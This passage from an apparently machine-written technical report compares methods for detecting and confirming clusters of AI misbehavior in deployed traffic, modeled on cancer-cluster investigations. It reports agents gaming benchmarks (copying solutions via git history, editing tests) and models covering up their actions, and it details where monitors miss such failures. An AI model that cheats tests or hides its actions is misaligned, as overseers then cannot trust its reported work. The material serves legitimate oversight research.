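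Clio's minimum group size can hide small clusters. If the company in the running example ran Clio only on its 1,000 flagged conversations, with a minimum of 50 per group, the 12 flagged conversations from the region of 400 would never appear as their own group.

Tamkin and colleagues consider Clio, even without a minimum cluster size, unsuited to finding rare events such as a single case of extreme misuse, and they warn that it can't prove a behavior is absent. K-means assigns every conversation to a cluster, so a few odd ones usually end up in a larger group on a similar subject.

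Clio can group conversations by something other than topic, but somebody has to think of the facet first. If the facet were "How does the user want the model to answer?", conversations containing "just say yes or no" would probably end up together, even if they covered 20 subjects.

The system's results also depend on how researchers word their questions. In 2026, Anthropic renamed the system Anthropic Insights and let three outside research groups use it to study about 250,000 conversations each. *Enabling independent research on how people use Claude* (2026) reports that the system sorted conversations into misleading categories when questions were poorly phrased. These errors were hard to catch because nobody could read the conversations. The researchers first tested their questions on WildChat, a public set of conversations, but some questions that worked there failed on Claude traffic.

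Anthropic's *Appendix to “Enabling independent research on how people use Claude”* (2026) gives further warnings, several of which apply directly to searches for misbehavior:

- If a question asks for a problem in every conversation, Claude will find one, however minor. The question should allow "nothing notable" as an answer.
- The prompts for the summaries favor recall over precision, so they may describe ordinary agreement as "uncritical sycophancy".
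- Two runs on the same data produce different groups, and differences in size may be random.
- The published accuracy figures apply to topics. Anthropic had not validated questions about the model's behavior in the original paper.

Anthropic therefore recommends using fixed categories to measure how common a behavior is, and using the open-ended groups only to understand what each category contains. It also plans to raise the minimum sizes substantially in future studies, which will make small clusters even harder for outside researchers to find.

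*CALLIOPE* (2026) describes a similar system that doesn't use embeddings. One of its tests checks whether a group has a common theme. An AI model is given several summaries from the group and one from another group, and has to pick the one that doesn't belong. In the study of Domino and PlaneSpot, however, groups with an obvious theme were no more likely than other groups to be real weak spots.

### How Hodoscope compares groups of agents

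*Hodoscope* (Zhong, Saxena and Raghunathan, 2026) looks for actions that are more common in one group of agent runs than in others. This might find misbehavior that an AI judge misses. For example, some agents on SWE-bench, a programming benchmark, had used the command "git log" to look through a project's history and copy the correct solution. When Zhong and colleagues showed such an action to Claude Opus 4.6, the model described it as "a routine investigation step". It identified the cheating only after they gave it a report describing the problem.

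Hodoscope first splits each run into actions. A model summarizes each action in two short lines, one for what the agent did and one for why, leaving out project-specific names. Without this step, actions would tend to group by project instead of by behavior. Hodoscope then embeds each summary and places the actions on a two-dimensional map, with similar ones close together.

To compare the groups, Hodoscope estimates how densely each group's actions fill every part of the map:

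density difference = density of this group − average density of the other groups

The map shows areas with a positive density difference in red, and a reviewer clicks on points there to read the actions. Hodoscope can also suggest a review order. At each step, it multiplies a weight that rises with the density difference by the distance to the nearest action already picked, then picks the action with the highest product. The reviewer sees distinctive actions early without reading dozens of near-copies.

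Zhong and colleagues describe the density difference as a visual guide, "not as a statistical test". The density difference can also rank areas differently from a scan statistic. Suppose a group has 10,000 actions, and two areas of the map are equally large. The first area contains 3% of the group's actions and 2.5% of the other groups', and the second contains 0.4% and 0.1%. The first has the larger density difference, at 0.5 percentage points against 0.3. But the second has the higher Poisson score if the other groups' shares give the expected counts. The first area then has 300 actions where 250 are expected, which scores 4.7, and the second has 40 where 10 are expected, which scores 25.5.

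### What Hodoscope found

Zhong and colleagues tested Hodoscope on more than 63,000 actions from three benchmarks. The new discovery came from Commit0, where agents have to rewrite code that has been removed from a project. MiniMax-M2.5 stood out because it used the project's history, which still contained the original code. After the benchmark's maintainers removed the history, the model's score fell from 50.0% to 18.8%, and its average running time rose from 376 to 1,404 seconds.

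Four other models lost about 12.5 points each. All the published scores are multiples of one-sixteenth, which suggests there were only 16 tasks. If so, MiniMax-M2.5 lost five tasks and the others lost two each, and ordinary variation between runs could partly explain these losses.

In the other two tests, Zhong and colleagues rediscovered known misbehavior. On ImpossibleBench, whose tasks an agent can pass only by cheating, they compared GPT-5's actions with its actions on the original, solvable tasks and found several kinds of cheating, such as changing a task's tests. On SWE-bench, they compared iQuest-Coder-V1 with four other models and found the "git log" exploit, which made up only 79 of iQuest-Coder-V1's 4,006 actions.

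They then measured how many actions a reviewer would have to read before reaching the first confirmed case. The table gives averages over ten repetitions.

| Review order | Commit0 | ImpossibleBench | SWE-bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hodoscope | 1 | 4 | 3 |
| Hodoscope without comparing groups | 1 | 62 | 4 |
| Hodoscope without action summaries | 3 | 8 | 31 |
| Random | 6 | 91 | 29 |

Hodoscope reduced the work by a factor of 6 to 23 compared with random reading. But comparing groups made a large difference only on ImpossibleBench. In the other two tests, starting with the densest parts of the map worked almost as well.

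The figures also assume that the reviewer is already looking at the right group. On Commit0, Zhong and colleagues counted only actions by MiniMax-M2.5. A reviewer who didn't know which model to suspect might have to go through a separate list for each model.

A user of Hodoscope has to choose in advance which groups to compare. If misbehavior is equally common in all of them, the density difference won't reveal it, and a behavior that occurs in only a few runs may not form a visible cluster. The tests used benchmark runs, where many agents attempt the same tasks. In real traffic, the groups may differ because their users make different requests. An AI company could reduce this problem by comparing an old and a new model on similar traffic during a gradual rollout.

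Zhong and colleagues also added six examples of cheating found with Hodoscope to the instructions for AI judges. This helped weaker judges but made a stronger one, GPT-5.4-mini, worse. It caught 86% of cheating runs without the examples and 58% with them, wrongly flagging 5% of honest runs in both cases. The examples may have made it focus too narrowly on those kinds of cheating, so a company should test how new examples affect its judge before adding them to the instructions it uses.

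### Failures unlike the training data

Another approach is to flag any conversation that differs from the monitor's training data. *Benchmarking and Improving Monitors for Out-Of-Distribution Alignment Failure in LLMs* (Feng, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026) presents a benchmark called MOOD to test this. Existing safety classifiers may already have been trained on most known failures, so Feng and colleagues trained their own on data that left out seven kinds of failure, then tested whether the classifiers could recognize them.

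Feng and colleagues combined a classifier with two measures of unfamiliarity. Perplexity is high when a model trained on safe conversations predicts the words poorly. Mahalanobis distance measures how far a conversation's internal activations are from the average for safe conversations, adjusted for how much the activations normally vary in each direction. They set each threshold so that it flagged 1% of familiar, safe conversations.

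| Kind of failure | Caught by classifier alone | Caught with both measures added |
|---|---|---|
| Jailbreaks (prompts that get around safety training) | 46.3% | 70.0% |
| Lying about missing or failed tools | 0.6% | 0.7% |
| Hiding the use of tools | 2.8% | 2.2% |
| Insecure code | 0.0% | 0.6% |
| Scheming | 37.1% | 51.4% |
| Extreme sycophancy | 49.9% | 59.9% |
| Trying to control the user | 82.7% | 89.7% |

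Feng and colleagues report that average recall, the share of failures caught, rose from 38.8% to 45.7%. These averages include a test set of familiar failures, 90.8% of which the classifier caught on its own. For the seven unfamiliar kinds, average recall rose from 31.3% to 39.2%.

The monitors caught almost none of the failures involving tools or insecure code, which are especially relevant to agents. Perplexity did poorly on lies about tools because only a few words in such a conversation are unusual, and averaging over the whole conversation hides them.

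Unfamiliar conversations are often harmless. When Feng and colleagues translated safe conversations into Swahili, the classifier alone flagged none, but the version with Mahalanobis distance flagged 98.4%. Adding 20 harmless Swahili conversations to the distance measure's training data reduced the share flagged to 7.6%.

Even after the correction, the flags would create a false cluster. A region of 400 harmless Swahili conversations would have about 394 flags before the correction and 30 after it, while the usual 1% rate would give 4. The correction also requires someone to notice that the flagged conversations are harmless.

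The 1% false-positive rate is too high for a monitor that reads all traffic. Suppose 100 of 100,000 conversations contain an unfamiliar kind of failure. At the average recall of 39.2%, the combined monitor would catch about 39 and wrongly flag about 999 other conversations, so only about 4% of its flags would be correct.

### Anomalies in a model's internal features

*Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models* (Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose, 2025) tests whether detectors can use a model's internal features to tell when it is behaving abnormally. The researchers trained Mistral 7B and Llama 3.1 8B to answer correctly when a prompt contained certain names and to use a faulty rule when it contained others. They trained the detectors only on easy questions with correct answers, then tested them on harder questions with new names.

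The best of these detectors had an average AUC of 0.85 on Mistral and 0.76 on Llama (guessing would give 0.5). Results varied greatly between tasks. On Llama, the detectors averaged 0.97 for squaring numbers but 0.49 for questions about city populations and 0.53 for judging whether a text was positive or negative. No detector worked well for all models and tasks.

Running several detectors may not help much. The scores from two activation-based methods had a correlation of 0.97 across tasks and layers, so they tended to succeed and fail on the same tasks. In an earlier version of the test, every normal prompt contained the same name, and detection was usually easier, probably because the detectors were reacting partly to the name rather than to the faulty reasoning. In real traffic, a detector could similarly react to a new customer's unusual formatting.

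Methods that need no examples of the fault tend to be less accurate. *Layerwise Convergence Fingerprints for Runtime Misbehavior Detection in Large Language Models* (2026) compares such a method with classifiers trained on examples of attacks that use hidden triggers. On Llama-3-8B, 9.4% of attacks succeeded against the method that needs no examples, compared with 5.6% against the best classifier. A company looking for an unknown fault has no examples to train on, so the difference is a rough estimate of the accuracy it loses.

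### Newer laboratory systems

OpenAI's Deployment Simulation, the method behind the study by Williams and colleagues, comes closest to providing an expected count. Before releasing a new model, OpenAI uses recent conversations to predict how often it will misbehave. In a version based on public data, OpenAI had five models write new final replies to about 100,000 WildChat conversations, then graded the replies for 19 kinds of misbehavior and safety problems.

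The company in the running example could use such simulations to calculate an expected count of cases for each region. If 2% of the simulated replies in a region are cases, 400 real conversations there should produce about 8. This would help find faults that appear only after release, such as a broken search tool. But a fault already present in the simulation would raise the expected count too, so the company should also scan the simulated replies. The method still depends on a list of known kinds of misbehavior.

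OpenAI's LASER system combines simple classifiers with reasoning models to choose which data are most worth evaluating. This could reduce the cost of reading traffic, but OpenAI would have to reweight the results, as Pinterest does, to estimate a rate of misbehavior.

Anthropic also monitors stored agent sessions. The *Claude Mythos Preview System Card* reports that this monitoring found clear cases of earlier versions of the model covering up their actions in fewer than one in a million Claude Code transcripts. For behavior this rare, even two cases close together would be striking. At a rate of one in a million, a region of 400 transcripts would contain 0.0004 cases on average. If the cases are independent, the chance that any of 5,000 such regions has two or more in a week is at most about 1 in 2,500. This calculation applies only to cases that people have confirmed, not to an AI judge's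 flags.

Searches up to early December 2026 found no published example of a formal scan statistic applied to live language-model traffic. The searches did not cover every laboratory's reports in full, and companies may run such scans without publishing the results. The closest example found was *Weakly Supervised Detection of Hallucinations in LLM Activations*, which ran subset scans on stored sentences. In one test on the OPT model, the scan returned about 13% of the sentences when 10% were expected to be false, and had higher precision than a classifier trained on labeled examples.

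### Four questions for each system

| System | What labels does it need? | Does it estimate an expected count? | Does it correct for the search? | Is there a published false-alarm rate? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clio | None for grouping; AI scores or flags for finding harm | No | No | No |
| Hodoscope | The group each run belongs to | No, but other groups serve as a comparison | No | No |
| MOOD monitors | Safe and unsafe conversations of familiar kinds | No | No | Only for single conversations: 1% by design, up to 98.4% on Swahili |
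| Internal-feature detectors of Johnston and colleagues | Examples of normal behavior | No | No | No, only AUC |

The Spotlight doesn't estimate an expected count or correct for its search either. In OpenAI's study of worsening moods, Sheahan applied a correction for multiple comparisons to differences between model versions, not to a search over regions.

A company could add the missing steps to Clio fairly easily. Because the judge's flags played no part in the grouping, the company could run the usual Monte Carlo test by shuffling the flags and keeping the same groups. Without such a test, an analyst who colors the map by flag rate can easily mistake chance variation for a pattern.

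For Hodoscope, the company would have to shuffle whole runs between groups, because actions within a run are related. It would also have to redraw the map after each shuffle, because Hodoscope uses the group labels to balance the groups before drawing it. The test would be of little use for comparing different models, because they differ in so many harmless ways that the result would almost always be statistically significant. It would be more useful for comparing two weeks of traffic from the same model.

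The company can also measure false alarms by randomly splitting one week's runs from a single model into two groups and giving them to reviewers as if they came from different models. Any difference the reviewers report is due to chance, even if the actions themselves are real misbehavior. Repeating this with several weeks of runs would show how often reviewers report such differences.

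## Confirming a suspected cluster and finding its cause

After an alarm, a company has to find out whether the region's rate of misbehavior is really higher than normal and, if so, why. Health departments investigate the same questions about disease in stages, so they can drop a suspected cluster early if it has a simple explanation.

### The CDC's stages and their AI equivalents

In the CDC's 2013 guidelines, Abrams and colleagues describe four steps. Foster and colleagues rearrange these steps into three phases in the current guidelines, which date from December 2022 according to the CDC's *Availability of Final Guidelines for Examining Unusual Patterns of Cancer* (2022).

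| 2013 step | Current phase | What a health department does | Equivalent for an AI system |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Initial response | 1 | Asks which cancers occurred, where and when | Read the flagged conversations |
| 2. Assessment | 2 | Compares observed with expected cases | Count cases in fresh conversations |
| 3. Feasibility | 3 | Checks whether a study could find a cause | Check that engineers can rerun the conversations |
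| 4. Epidemiologic study | 3 | Looks for exposures linked to the disease | Change the inputs and the model version |

A department may close an inquiry at the first step if the patients are blood relatives, have unrelated kinds of cancer, or moved to the area too recently for anything there to have caused their disease. When the alarm comes from software, Levin-Rector and colleagues recommend checking the patient list for duplicates and wrong addresses. An AI company can similarly check the 12 flagged conversations for copies, tests by its own staff and obvious judge errors.

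At the second step, the department calculates the ratio of observed to expected cases and a 95% confidence interval. Foster and colleagues give this formula:

interval = (√observed ± 0.98)² / expected

For 12 cases against an expected 4, the ratio is 3 and the interval runs from 1.5 to 4.9. Abrams and colleagues suggest that a department might close an inquiry if the ratio is below 2, the interval includes 1 and there are fewer than 10 cases. They would encourage it to continue if the ratio is above 4, the interval excludes 1 and there are at least 10 possibly related cases. The region of 400 conversations falls between these examples. Its interval is also not adjusted for the search over 5,000 regions, so it overstates the evidence.

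Abrams and colleagues also suggest checking the rate of a cancer unrelated to the suspected cause. If that cancer is also more common than expected, the population figure may be wrong. An AI company could similarly check the rate of an unrelated kind of misbehavior in the same region. If flattery, invented citations and insecure code all appear to have tripled, an error in the AI judge or the traffic count is a more likely explanation than three new faults.

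The current guidelines put less weight on statistical significance, which is now one of ten criteria. Some of the criteria concern environmental hazards, and a department may follow up on a hazard even if the number of cancers is normal. Similarly, a company that finds a broken search tool while checking a weak alarm should repair the tool whether or not there is a cluster.

Even a clear excess may not justify a full study. Abrams and colleagues advise closing the inquiry at the third step if there are only a few cases or no suspected hazard. In Fallon, Nevada, investigators confirmed a significant increase in childhood leukemia and continued their inquiry, but found no significant association with any environmental contaminant.

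### Drawing fresh conversations

Foster and colleagues describe the methods of environmental epidemiology as "observational, not experimental". Investigators can't expose half a town to a chemical and wait to see who gets ill. A company that runs an AI model can do something close to such an experiment by drawing new conversations from the region, rerunning the model on them, changing one feature of the input at a time and comparing model versions.

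The company should start by testing new conversations, because the 12 cases that raised suspicion probably overstate the true rate. Suppose it draws 2,000 conversations that weren't in the original scan. The judge should flag about 20 of them at the normal rate of 1%, or about 60 if the rate has really tripled. The company could count the cluster as confirmed if the judge flags at least 31. The table shows how well this test works, and how well it works with 8,000 conversations and a threshold of 101.

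| True rate | Expected flags in 2,000 | Chance of at least 31 | Expected flags in 8,000 | Chance of at least 101 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 20 | 1.3% | 80 | 1.3% |
| 1.5 times normal | 30 | 45% | 120 | 96% |
| 2 times normal | 40 | 94% | 160 | Over 99.9% |
| 3 times normal | 60 | Over 99.9% | 240 | Over 99.9% |

With the smaller sample, the test almost never misses a tripled rate, but it misses a rate 1.5 times normal more than half the time. A negative result is therefore good evidence against a large excess but weak evidence against a small one.

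This second test makes a high rate of false alarms much easier to tolerate. A company with ten false alarms a year would mistakenly confirm one only about once every seven years.

The test works only if the company fixes the region's boundary, the case definition and the threshold before it looks at the new sample. The company also needs a rule that assigns new conversations to the region without using the judge's flags. Taking only one conversation per user prevents one persistent user from confirming the cluster alone.

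The region gets only 400 conversations a week, so collecting 2,000 takes five weeks. Older stored conversations are quicker to get, but they don't help if the fault began last week.

Having the model answer the original 400 requests five times each would save time and can help explain the cases, but it can't show that the region as a whole has a raised rate. If the 12 flagged requests are just hard ones, on which the model fails half the time, they alone would produce about 30 cases among the 2,000 replies. One more case anywhere else would then confirm the cluster, even if the next 400 requests in the region are no harder than average.

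### Why the judge can't confirm its own flags

The new sample rules out chance, but the judge will make the same kind of error on it. If the judge's specificity in the region has fallen from 99.5% to 97.5%, as in the earlier calculation, the judge will flag about 60 of the 2,000 fresh conversations even if true cases are no more common there than elsewhere.

People therefore need to read the flagged conversations, as they would for the original 12. The threshold also has to change, because about half of the judge's flags are wrong even in ordinary traffic. With 10 real flags expected in 2,000 ordinary conversations, a threshold of 18 gives a false confirmation about 1.4% of the time. Reviewers should also read some flagged conversations from elsewhere, without knowing which are which, so that they don't become stricter when they expect a problem.

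Human review can show that many suspected failures are not real. *Claim Automation using Large Language Model* (2026) tested a model that suggests repairs, and an AI judge gave low scores to 81 of 1,500 answers. People inspected those 81 and found that a substantial fraction differed from the reference answers only in wording or level of detail.

A second AI judge is a weaker check, especially if it sees the same evidence as the first. *Action-Space Shaping for LLM Agents* (2026) used fixed rules to sort 150 failed agent runs into seven types of failure, then asked three AI models to do the same. No model chose either of two types that the rules had assigned to 45 of the runs. The models weren't shown the information that defined those types, so they could agree with each other and all be wrong.

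A company can check for some kinds of misbehavior without using judges. For example, it can look up a citation in a legal database to see whether it was invented, or compare a user's files before and after an agent's session.

### Changing one feature at a time

Once the company has confirmed the cluster, it can test possible causes. *TRUE* (2026) describes a method for reasoning problems. An AI model first compares wrong answers with correct solutions to suggest what went wrong. The method then adds the suspected factor to problems the tested model had solved, and removes or simplifies it in problems the tested model had failed. If a change alters the correct answer, the method recalculates it. Finally, the method gives each factor a Shapley value, the factor's average effect when added to different combinations of the other factors.

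Suppose the 400 conversations all contain the phrase "just say yes or no". The company can remove the phrase from requests in the region and add it to similar requests from elsewhere. The table shows three possible results, as the number of cases in 2,000 replies of each kind.

| Region, with phrase | Region, phrase removed | Elsewhere, phrase added | Elsewhere, without phrase | Likely explanation |
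|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 20 | 60 | 20 | The phrase |
| 60 | 60 | 20 | 20 | Something else about the requests |
| 60 | 20 | 20 | 20 | The phrase together with something else |

Testing in both directions matters because removing the phrase alone can't distinguish the first result from the third.

An edit can also change more than the company intended. Without the phrase, the model writes longer answers, so it has more chances to invent a citation. The company could test this by asking for short answers with different wording. It should also have people check flags from both the edited and the original requests, since the judge may be less accurate on one-word replies.

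AI models can suggest factors to test, but their suggestions are often wrong. *Auditing black-box clinical prediction models with a large language model* (2026) planted flaws in medical prediction models and had a language model look for them by requesting predictions. The language model found nearly every planted flaw, but it also reported problems in almost every model with no planted flaw. Only about one in nine of the unexpected relationships it reported held up in later patients, though that was twice the rate for randomly chosen pairs of factors.

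*Revealing Hidden Model Behaviors with Task-Specific Self-Reports* (2026) points out that a method that confidently names the wrong behavior is worse than one that finds nothing, because it misleads the auditor. Naming the wrong cause is harmful too, because an engineer may spend a week fixing something that was never broken. Testing the suspected cause with an experiment on a few thousand replies usually takes less time.

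### Comparing versions

The company can also run the same requests on the previous model. If the old model produces 20 cases and the new one 60, the update probably introduced the fault. If both produce 60, the fault predates the update, and the company may have only just noticed it.

The comparison should cover the whole product, including system prompts, tools and the software that manages the conversation. The bug that made Claude Code forgetful was in that software, so a test of the model alone would have missed it. *Why Does the LLM Stop Computing* (2026) examined 705 failures reported by users of open-source language models and traced the main problems to the software environment, configuration and deployment rather than to flaws in the models. People who install models themselves have more of these problems than customers of a finished product, so the finding may not fully apply to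 finished products.

If several things changed at once, engineers can restore them one by one. They should also try restoring them together, because two changes that are harmless on their own can cause a fault in combination.

### Can people describe what a machine has found?

Before engineers can test a cause, someone has to work out what the conversations in a region have in common. In a 2023 study, Johnson and colleagues asked three people to describe each of a set of groups of photographs. All three gave the same description for only 25% of the groups found by the algorithms Domino and PlaneSpot, and each gave a different description for 30%. The researchers couldn't test 44 of the study's 180 descriptions, which included those of random errors, because they couldn't find at least 15 matching photographs for each.

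People can reasonably disagree about how to describe a region. *Efficient Failure Pattern Identification of Predictive Algorithms* (Nguyen and Nguyen, 2023) gives the example of two medical experts who reasonably interpret the same misclassified brain scans differently. A company can have several people describe a region independently, then test each description on fresh conversations, because the search that found the region may have left out conversations where the model behaved well.

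In *Towards a More Rigorous Science of Blindspot Discovery in Image Classification Models*, Plumb, Johnson and colleagues (2022) planted blind spots in models so they would know every true one and could count a method's false discoveries. They trained the models to detect squares in simple images of colored shapes, but mislabeled the training images in certain groups, such as those with both a square and a circle. They made 100 such test setups with one to three blind spots each. An earlier version, *Evaluating Systemic Error Detection Methods Using Synthetic Images*, reports that existing methods did relatively poorly when a model had several blind spots and were sensitive to their settings. A company could test its reviewers by training a model to misbehave on one kind of request and checking whether they find the misbehavior.

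People do better when they can test an idea immediately. In *Adaptive Testing of Computer Vision Models*, Gao, Ilharco and colleagues (2023) gave 40 people a tool that finds new photographs to match a written description. The users marked the model's errors, and the tool then looked for similar photographs. The groups they found had failure rates two to three times as high as those of the groups Domino found. With this feedback, users also found almost twice as many failures as they did with a plain search. But the tool drew on five billion images from the internet, so these failure rates don't show how often users of a real product would encounter the problem.

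Later work on language models has had mixed results. Stringham, Hashemi Chaleshtori and colleagues (2025), in *Teaching People LLM's Errors and Getting it Right*, first identified school subjects and math skills on which a model got at least a third of its answers wrong. They then tested whether automatic methods could describe these known weaknesses from the model's answers. An AI judge rated how well the descriptions matched the weaknesses on a scale from 1 to 5.

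Giving a language model all the wrong answers and asking what they had in common scored between 2.2 and 4.5, depending on the data and model. IntegrAI, which groups embeddings, never scored above 3.3, but another embedding method reached 4.5 on one set of math questions, so grouping by embedding doesn't always do worse. The scores also don't account for false weaknesses that a method reports, which would matter a lot to a company.

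Stringham and colleagues then taught 20 people descriptions of a model's strengths and weaknesses, and 18 of them got better at predicting when the model would fail. The study used the same questions before and after the lesson and had no untaught comparison group, so practice may explain part of the gain. People's accuracy fell on some subjects, from 64% to 12% on moral scenarios and from 50% to 8% on machine learning, apparently because they applied descriptions to questions that didn't clearly fit. A company should therefore check that two people given the same description of a region pick out the same conversations.

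Automatic searches can also find far more groups than people can check. *FailureAtlas* (2025) looked for the simplest combinations of objects and attributes that make image generators fail, and found 247,430 for one model and 439,942 for another. The second model was more robust. The search stops exploring a branch once a simple prompt fails, so it examined more than twice as many combinations for that model. *ProbeLLM* (2026), by contrast, reports that language models with more errors had more failure clusters. The number of clusters found is therefore a poor measure of how badly a model behaves.

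### Histories that can't be rerun

Some misbehavior develops over months. A user may slowly come to believe a delusion while the model agrees a little more each week. The company can have a new model write a different final reply, but it can't know how the user would have answered a different reply in the first week. Simulated users can help only as far as they behave like real ones. An agent's work is similarly hard to rerun if nobody saved the files and websites it was using.

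Cancer investigators have the same trouble with old addresses. Goodman and colleagues report that in a study of bladder cancer in Michigan, a commercial directory's record of where people had lived matched their own accounts for 71.5% of participants. They still consider such directories much better than assuming that nobody moved. A partial log of a long conversation may likewise be worth using, as long as the company doesn't treat it as complete.

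### Small groups and privacy

If a region gets only 40 conversations a week, collecting 2,000 takes almost a year. Collecting 200 takes five weeks, but the expected number of flags is then only 2 at the normal rate and 6 at the tripled rate. If the company confirms a cluster when it sees 6 or more flags, it will wrongly confirm a region with a normal rate 1.7% of the time and catch a tripled rate only 55% of the time. Testers can write more requests of the same kind, but these may lack whatever makes the real ones go wrong.

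For groups too small to test statistically, Foster and colleagues suggest a case series, in which investigators collect more information about each patient and look for what they have in common. The AI equivalent is to study each conversation closely, along with the tools and instructions the model had. Either kind of study can suggest a cause to test, but it can't show that the rate of illness or misbehavior is higher than expected.

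Small groups are also the hardest to study without exposing someone. Many health agencies may not publish tables for small areas, because a cell with only a few cases could identify a patient. A description such as "Danish-speaking users asking about a rare disease" could likewise identify a user. Some users and business customers also don't let staff read their conversations. The company may then have to ask permission or rely on invented requests, and accept weaker evidence.

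### Real clusters without a single cause

A confirmed cluster may contain several unrelated faults. In *Claim Automation*, no single type of error dominated the real failures. *CB-SLICE* gives the example of an image classifier that does badly on blond men, whose errors on young men and on men with rosy cheeks may be separate problems. New York's health department can run a second scan inside a cluster to see whether the cases are concentrated in one part of it. An AI company that finds such a part can test it separately.

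Other clusters result from many small influences. Removing any one feature might then reduce the 60 flags only to 55, a difference too small to distinguish from ordinary variation. The company would need much larger samples to measure each effect, and might still find no single feature that an engineer could switch off to fix the problem.

An AI company can act before it knows the cause. Abrams and colleagues tell health departments not to delay useful measures, such as cancer screening or removing a hazard, while they decide on a study or wait for its results. Similarly, the company can send requests from the region to a different model, have the agent ask before deleting files, or train the model on better answers to such requests. It should then draw another 2,000 conversations from the region to see whether the number of flags has fallen back toward 20, and check whether the change has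 worsened responses to similar requests outside the region.
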